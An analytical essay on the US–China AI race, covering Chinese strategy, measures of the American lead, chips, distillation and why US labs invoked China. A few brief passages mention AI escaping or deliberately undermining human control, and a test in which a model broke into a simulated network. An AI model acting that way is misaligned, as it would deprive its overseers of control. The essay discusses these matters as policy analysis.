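Amodei's September plan lets American labs slow down only by as much as they lead China. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Both men assumed that China is racing towards the same goal and is close behind. The evidence that China is close behind is much stronger than the evidence that it is racing towards the same goal.

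### China's plans for AI

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, focuses on getting industries to use the technology. Transformer points out that the strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The government did mention AGI in its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, but said only that it would "explore development paths" for it.

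China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government with this view would mostly want to spread AI through its factories and hospitals, where being a few months behind the best model makes little difference. Building the best model first would matter more to a government that saw AI as a decisive weapon.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state-led AGI project would probably need. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. The country has a lot of manufacturing and specialised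 data, but too few advanced chips to rely entirely on ever-larger models.

The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but their spending is modest by American standards. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba, however, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that language models lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argues that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world.

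The writer of the Transformer article also helped write the paper it draws on, and a co-author of that paper calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Most of the specialists quoted tend to agree. Public plans also cannot rule out a secret programme, and companies can race without government orders. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) called it one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download.

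### Signs that Beijing treats AI as strategic

China's government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Anthropic says the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that its main chipmaking programmes began years before the American export controls, so they were not just a reaction to them. The sum is large for a government, but small compared with the $285.9 billion of American private investment that Stanford University's AI Index reports.

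China's army wants the technology too. According to Anthropic, it uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model to run inside military networks. A university with close ties to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to make training data for monitoring social media.

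This is good evidence that the Chinese military, like the American military, is adopting AI. It is weak evidence about AGI, because these researchers were building small, specialised tools using cheap, outdated models.

Beijing's handling of chip imports is harder to reconcile with the idea that China is racing. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. By late April, Nvidia had sold none to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was because the Chinese government "has not let them buy the chips", according to eyeonchina's *Where Are They Now* (2026).

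A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power within two or three years would probably have taken the H200s. Beijing seems to have preferred to save the customers for its own chipmakers, which makes more sense if it expects the contest to last for decades. But it may also have known that Chinese labs could use American chips in other countries.

There is therefore good evidence that China wants to be the leading AI power. Whether its government is racing to build AGI first is disputed, and there is little direct evidence that it is. Amodei's fear does not depend entirely on the government racing, since a Chinese company could build powerful AI for commercial reasons and the Party could then take control of it. Altman's argument that there is "no third option" depends on it more, because a government that mainly wants useful AI in its factories might agree to limits on the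 most dangerous models.

Who is ahead also depends on what each country is trying to lead in. Bauschard notes that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. American labs could then win the race to build the most capable model, which Beijing had not entered, and still lose the race to put AI into wide use, which Beijing had.

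### Estimates of the lead in months

Testers usually measure the lead by finding the American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between their releases. In written answers to Congress in September 2025, Clark gave estimates from Anthropic's testing team. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own servers in April. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later test. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the newest figure and cites pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

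| Date | Source | Chinese model | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best at each point | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| January 2025 | Clark | DeepSeek R1 | 6 months, down from 18 |
| May 2025 | Clark | Updated R1 | About 6 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
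| November 2026 | Ahmed | Leading models | Possibly up to 9 months |

Clark's claim that the American lead fell from 18 months to six is the most dramatic of these estimates and the hardest to check, because he did not explain how Anthropic had worked out either number. Epoch AI never found a gap of more than 14 months. Clark called the narrowing temporary, but none of the later estimates comes near 18 months. In May 2026 Anthropic said only that American models were "at least several months" ahead.

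Since R1, the American lead has stayed at roughly four to nine months, with no clear trend, which is much less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. But the claim that the United States is ahead is well supported, since Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. People who follow the news might reasonably have thought it was more capable. Z.ai ranked it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at its release, and according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the model "rocked the internet".

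A month later, Moonshot published results for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). British and American government testers then tried K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, but they gave some cause for alarm because K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network by itself in one of ten attempts.

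V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind by CAISI's estimate. Developers choose which results to publish, and a model may have seen the questions in public benchmarks during training. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private CAISI test that asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it chose its tests in advance and could reproduce DeepSeek's result on the science questions. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls.

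### Why the gap looks smaller as a percentage

Journalists often report the gap as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford's index put it at 2.7 percent. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence found a "record-low" 6 percent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent, also the lowest on record. These figures cannot all come from the same series, because 6 percent would not have been a record low in June if 2.7 percent had already been reported in April.

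Under CAISI's method, a small percentage gap can correspond to a large difference in ability. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50 percent when ability equals difficulty.

On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 13 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a hard task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 97 percent of the time, the gap is less than three percentage points. Almost any two good models will therefore get similar scores on a benchmark full of easy questions.

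None of these measures covers models the labs withhold from the public. Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic's selected partners could use, scored 80 percent on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 42 for GLM-5.2. Chinese labs may be withholding models too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios it would be "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume they had the best ones.

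### The gap in chips

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in models. According to an analysis of company plans that Anthropic cited, Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. David Feith of the Hudson Institute compared individual chips and found that Nvidia's best was five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

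China's total supply also includes foreign chips, so the national gap is smaller. Parrack put it at about nine to one, and a study cited by Anthropic projected roughly 11 to one if Washington tightened its controls.

The exact size of the American lead in chips is uncertain. In December 2025, Chhabra estimated that American chips were four times as good and perhaps a hundred times as numerous, which implies a lead of 400 to one. Five months later, Anthropic cited a lead of 25 to one. The two estimates are consistent only if they count different chips. But nobody in this debate seriously disputes that the gap is large. Clark noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named access to advanced chips as the company's main constraint.

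The effect of that gap on the models is much less clear. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and that OpenAI used perhaps 16 times as many for GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores only five points higher on Epoch AI's index, less than the roughly eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Chinese labs can stay close to American ones partly because a lab that follows knows what works and can skip the failed experiments. American labs also use much of their compute to serve customers, which leaves less for research. Chinese labs probably also benefit from copying, and from American chips they are not supposed to have.

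### Distillation

In an early example of distillation, in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from universities into Chinese industry and that Beijing encourages it in general, though government documents do not tell companies to copy American models.

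In February 2026, the month OpenAI complained to Congress, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Defense One (2026) reported. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency named those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also described a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models while hiding where the requests come from.

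The agencies' account is detailed, but parts of it are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek had copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they gave would still end before those two American models came out.

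They also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had already denied in July that it built K3 through distillation. Fable 5 was still new in June and K3 came out in mid-July, so Moonshot could probably have used any copied answers only in the last stages of training.

At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials did not deny that distillation takes place, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. In public, the Chinese government has accused the United States of AI "hegemonism" and said that American companies do similar things. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors.

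The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The amount of text involved gives some support to the second view. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens, or fragments of text, whereas a frontier model is pretrained on trillions. But a small number of good worked solutions can teach a model a lot about reasoning, so copying may matter far more than its volume suggests. Copying may also leave gaps in a model's abilities, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason K3 did poorly at hacking.

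### Smuggled and rented chips

The evidence on smuggling comes mostly from prosecutors and unnamed officials. Clark told Congress about a $390 million scheme in Singapore to send servers to DeepSeek. The Supermicro case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would be enough for very roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or twice the stock DeepSeek reportedly owned in early 2025.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do in Southeast Asia. Export controls have begun to cover remote cloud computing, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, but in September Amodei was still asking the US government to stop Chinese users from reaching foreign data centres. In mid-November the government announced further limits on China's access to chips.

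Chinese labs use all three routes, but nobody has shown how many months each one takes off the American lead. Anthropic's hope that closing them would produce a lead of one to two years is therefore only an informed guess.

American officials also say that Chinese labs depend on copying American models, while warning that China could overtake the United States. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a lab that depends on copying can stay close behind but has nobody left to copy once it catches up. The Shanghai researchers saw this problem in their own work and warned that too much distillation could leave Chinese developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

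## Why the labs changed their arguments

Chinese labs were already a few months behind the American frontier in 2023, and Beijing has shown little sign of racing to build AGI first. So China's own behaviour does little to explain why American labs began to justify their speed by the need to beat it. There are four other candidates:

- The labs' leaders changed their beliefs. They came to expect AGI sooner, and the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced them that China was close.
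- Their audience changed. The Trump administration wanted to hear about dominance and had little interest in risk.
- The argument paid. It helped the labs win contracts, get data centres built and fight laws such as California's SB 1047.
- Not much changed. People who worried about AI catastrophes had worried about China for years, and the labs drew on their ideas and hired some of them.

These explanations can overlap, and one that is true of OpenAI may be false of Anthropic. But they lead to different expectations about two things that outsiders can check.

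| Explanation | What a lab would tell different audiences in the same months | What it would do when its position cost it money or favour |
|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | Much the same thing | Keep it |
| Changed audience | What each wants to hear | Drop it once officials lose interest |
| Commercial interest | Whatever helps the business | Drop it once it hurts the business |
| Continuity | Much the same thing | Keep it |

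Only dates can show whether a lab changed its mind or held the same view all along. A lab that changed its mind should have started talking about China after something happened to change it, whereas if it had held the view all along, the argument should appear years earlier.

### Beliefs and audiences

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, too late to have started the change in the labs' arguments. Within days, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. But Altman had published his op-ed six months earlier, and Amodei had proposed his entente strategy three months earlier. Amodei also wrote that month that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, which suggests that they had not changed his mind.

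Shorter timelines fit the dates of the change better. In 2023 Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, and by October 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026. Somebody who expects AI to settle the balance of power within a few years will care a lot about who is ahead. But the same expectation also makes safety more urgent, and in September 2026 it led Amodei to ask everyone to slow down. Shorter timelines can therefore explain why he thought the question was pressing, but not why he first argued for going faster.

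The change of president has a similar problem as an explanation, because Altman published his op-ed while Joe Biden was in office, and Biden's officials hardly needed persuading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters, who wrote of their private conversations with those officials that "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". The administration had brought in its chip controls in October 2022, almost two years before the op-ed. So the labs were, at least in part, telling officials what they already believed about China. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, likewise finds that officials and policy pundits, who see AI as key to national security, have largely driven the framing. The dates support that finding, though a literature review can't show who persuaded whom.

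Trump's arrival does explain why safety mostly dropped out of the argument. In its October 2024 statement on the Biden memorandum, OpenAI promised that safety and accountability would guide its security work. Five months later, it barely mentioned safety in its submission to Trump's White House.

Interest in AI risk had also faded outside Washington. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Participants who wanted to present company safety frameworks had to arrange hurried sessions in hotels around the city.

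### What the argument was worth

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, thinks the race with China has been a business asset for a decade. Its paper *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how, from the mid-2010s, the industry cited China to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Companies that had wanted the government to leave them alone later also cited China to ask it for subsidies, infrastructure and protection, and OpenAI reportedly threatened to move its business abroad if it didn't get enough support.

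AI Now also points out that OpenAI changed its usage policy in January 2024 to allow military customers. Altman's op-ed making the public case about democracies came six months later. This order fits a commercial explanation, though a company that had privately come to believe the case might have done the same.

The argument about China could be useful against particular legislation, such as SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Transformer reports that a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The industry used the same argument in its campaign for a moratorium on all state AI laws. Lawfare quotes both a lobbyist, who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race, and advertisements that warned against letting China get the upper hand.

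An investor's website is not evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic thought, but the link to OpenAI became closer in August 2025. That month, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. Transformer reports that the fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Fifteen months later, Brockman and Altman were proposing limits on AI.

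Altman's public position on regulation also changed. In May 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in favour of an international agency to regulate superintelligence. In May 2025 he appeared at a Senate hearing where Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said much the same. Altman asked them for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

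The best evidence that commercial interest influenced the labs' arguments comes from comparing companies. They agree that America must win, but each tends to define winning in a way that helps its own business. Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", which means selling chips. Google wanted export rules that would burden its cloud business less. OpenAI wanted to build data centres for friendly governments. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, wanted to keep them from its Chinese competitors. These differences are unlikely to match the companies' financial interests this closely by chance, although people who share a belief can honestly disagree about what to do.

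Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concluded in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification.

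His conclusion is about where the story comes from, not whether the people telling it believe it. The term "US-associated actors" covers officials and think tanks as well as labs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows that some of them are probably sincere and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. It compares the technology lobby with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged access to information, and had their own narrow interest in competitive policies.

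Another criticism is about power more than money. Khlaaf and West (2025), of AI Now, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of a race lets AI companies decide how much danger everyone else has to accept. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr worked during an actual arms race, but he still proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to take it. AI has no agreed ceiling on risk, so the labs set their own.

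Khlaaf and West argue that warnings about existential risk, like warnings about China, let the industry replace proven safety engineering with looser tests of its own. If so, a lab that moved from one warning to the other changed less than it seems. Their case rests on history and concepts, and they did not measure whether any lab lowered a standard because of China. It fits Anthropic's 2026 training policy rather well, since the company now judges for itself whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. It fits less well with Amodei's refusal to let the Pentagon put Claude in fully autonomous weapons, because his reason was that the technology was not reliable enough, which is the test Khlaaf and West would apply.

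### People and ideas

"When the Chips are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the fullest history of the race narrative, and Transformer's article is largely based on it. It traces the narrative from 2017 to 2025 through politicians' testimony, advertisements, policy papers and press reports, and covers defence contractors and investors as well as the frontier labs. This evidence can show that companies used the argument, when they used it, and against which laws, but not what their motives were. Because the examples are all about China, they also don't show how often the same companies talked about other things.

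Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, credits the main work on the 2022 chip controls to a few people who overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, which researched existential risk. Another was Tarun Chhabra, who in 2025 asked the Senate on Anthropic's behalf for tighter controls.

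They also shared a funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, supported CSET, RAND (where Amodei found the entente strategy), and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It had given OpenAI $30 million. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic in 2025 and later advocated loosening the training pledge.

The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where the article's author works. Transformer discloses this. The article lists the foundation among the groups that shaped a policy the author criticises, which counts in the article's favour. But a historian without the connection might have given the foundation a larger or smaller role.

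Someone worried about human extinction could have good reasons to restrict access to chips. Belfield, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), described the chip controls as the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime". When fewer countries have nuclear weapons, there are fewer places where an accident or a reckless decision could happen. On this reading, the controls were a safety policy, and their effect on China was incidental.

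According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 that anybody might misuse advanced AI, but soon came to worry that China in particular might misuse it or reach AGI first. They then wanted to help American companies reach AGI as well as hold China back. If that is right, policymakers moved from safety to rivalry about two years before the labs did so in public.

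Shared employers and grants show that ideas could have travelled this way. Altman's reported warning in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" suggests that he knew the argument early. But the same field produced the opposite advice. Researchers at Matheny's old institute, who developed the 2013 race model, recommended building trust between rivals. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined in an earlier paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, how talk of a race might encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. Verity Harding, who ran public policy at Google DeepMind from 2016 to 2020, told WIRED that AI research in those years "was rooted in international cooperation". The labs had both sets of ideas to choose from, so continuity explains where the China argument came from better than it explains why they turned to it in 2024.

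### What the labs told different audiences

The first months of 2025 are a good test, because Anthropic and Google each addressed several audiences within weeks.

In his January essay on DeepSeek, Amodei called export controls existentially important and did not mention losing control of AI. Soon afterwards, he told Jordan Schneider that America could use part of its lead for safety. According to AI Now Institute, his statement on the Paris summit cited the danger of authoritarian governments gaining military dominance through AI as a reason to accelerate American leadership. Anthropic's March submission to the White House left out the idea of using part of the lead for safety. Amodei's forecast for powerful AI barely changed over these months.

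In February, Google published a safety framework that covered the risk of AI deliberately undermining human control, and Hassabis told Axios that a race makes AI harder to keep safe. In March, Google complained to the White House about "disproportionate attention to the risks".

The two companies brought up rivalry with authoritarian states almost everywhere, but told the White House far less about the danger of losing control of AI than they told specialists and interviewers. This pattern suggests that their worry about China was real, or at least settled, and that they changed how much they said about safety to suit the audience. The reason may be innocent, since a company answering a government's question will stick to the question, and its policy staff may not share its chief executive's views. But both companies chose what to leave out, even though the White House was the audience that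 could have acted on it.

### What they did when it cost them

Anthropic has the strongest record of sincerity among the labs. It gave up revenue by banning Chinese-owned customers and lost the government's business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. It also kept campaigning for chip controls after they had fallen out of favor, which a company that only wanted to please the government would not have done. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Trump administration's priority by October 2025 had become exporting American chips and models around the world. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and without imminent AGI the case for cutting off China's supply of chips is much weaker.

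Amodei accepted Gulf investment despite his warnings about authoritarian states, and Anthropic withdrew its training pledge when keeping it threatened to become expensive. Although the company was founded on safety, it gave up the most demanding part of its safety policy under pressure and kept most of its China policy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that China was just a pretext.

Some of Anthropic's positions are weaker evidence of its motives than they seem. In July 2026, more than 100 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive asking the US government not to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign, but it sells access to closed models and would probably gain from such restrictions.

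Google's signature raises a separate question about motives, because a Chinese developer can download open weights as easily as an American one. One speaker in Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* noted that Hassabis was releasing open-weight models even though, by Hassabis's own analysis, nobody can control them afterwards. The speaker considered calling this hypocrisy, then pointed out that the race would continue if Hassabis resigned. Every lab can make that argument, and motives are very hard to judge because a sincere believer in careful leadership and a businessman would both stay in the race.

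OpenAI's sincerity is harder to judge for a different reason. Data-centre subsidies, foreign partnerships, relief from state laws and free use of copyrighted text would all have helped the company even without competition from China. Its argument may still be sincere, but little of its behaviour distinguishes belief from self-interest.

The calls in late 2026 for a slowdown are some of the best evidence that the labs' beliefs changed. Amodei made his in September, when the president clearly did not want one, and Anthropic later delayed a model just after its shares began trading. Altman and Brockman made their proposal after the Democrats had won Congress, so OpenAI's change of mind coincided with a change in its political audience.

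### Whether the two arguments contradict each other

If the labs believed both arguments, their beliefs may have led to incompatible policies. The Internet Governance Project (2026) made this charge in August. In its account, one argument is that AI might escape human control, so people should slow down and cooperate globally. The other is that America is racing an adversary, so it should go as fast as it can and treat safety rules as roadblocks. The Project found it "weird" that so many of the same people wanted to believe both.

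Its main evidence was American policy that summer. In an executive order on 2 June, the government praised the country's refusal to burden AI companies with regulation, then asked those companies to give security agencies access to new models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, a ban that lasted until 30 June.

Employees of several AI companies, 1,324 in all, signed a letter in favour of pacing AI internationally. The Project attributed the letter to Anthropic, and also called the company incoherent for signing it while wanting to deny China chips. The request the Project quotes, for American support of "an international effort", does not exclude China. Sebastian Mallaby describes the tension more mildly in CFR's *The AI Trilemma*. He says that staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive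 conflict "in certain respects", which sounds more like trade-offs than a contradiction.

The best reply to the Project is that safety depends on how fast the most capable AI advances anywhere, while national advantage depends on the gap between countries. A country can slow down and keep its lead if its rival slows down too, or has far fewer chips. Rivals can also help each other with safety while still competing. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* uses this example to argue that countries should share ways of keeping AI under control, because no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

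This shows that Amodei's pacing plan is coherent, but it is a much weaker defense of the papers the labs sent to the White House in 2025, in which they asked for speed at home and didn't say when anyone should slow down. Even the nuclear example is only partly comparable, because the Americans gave up no missiles by telling Moscow about a better lock, but they would lose their lead if they slowed down for long enough.
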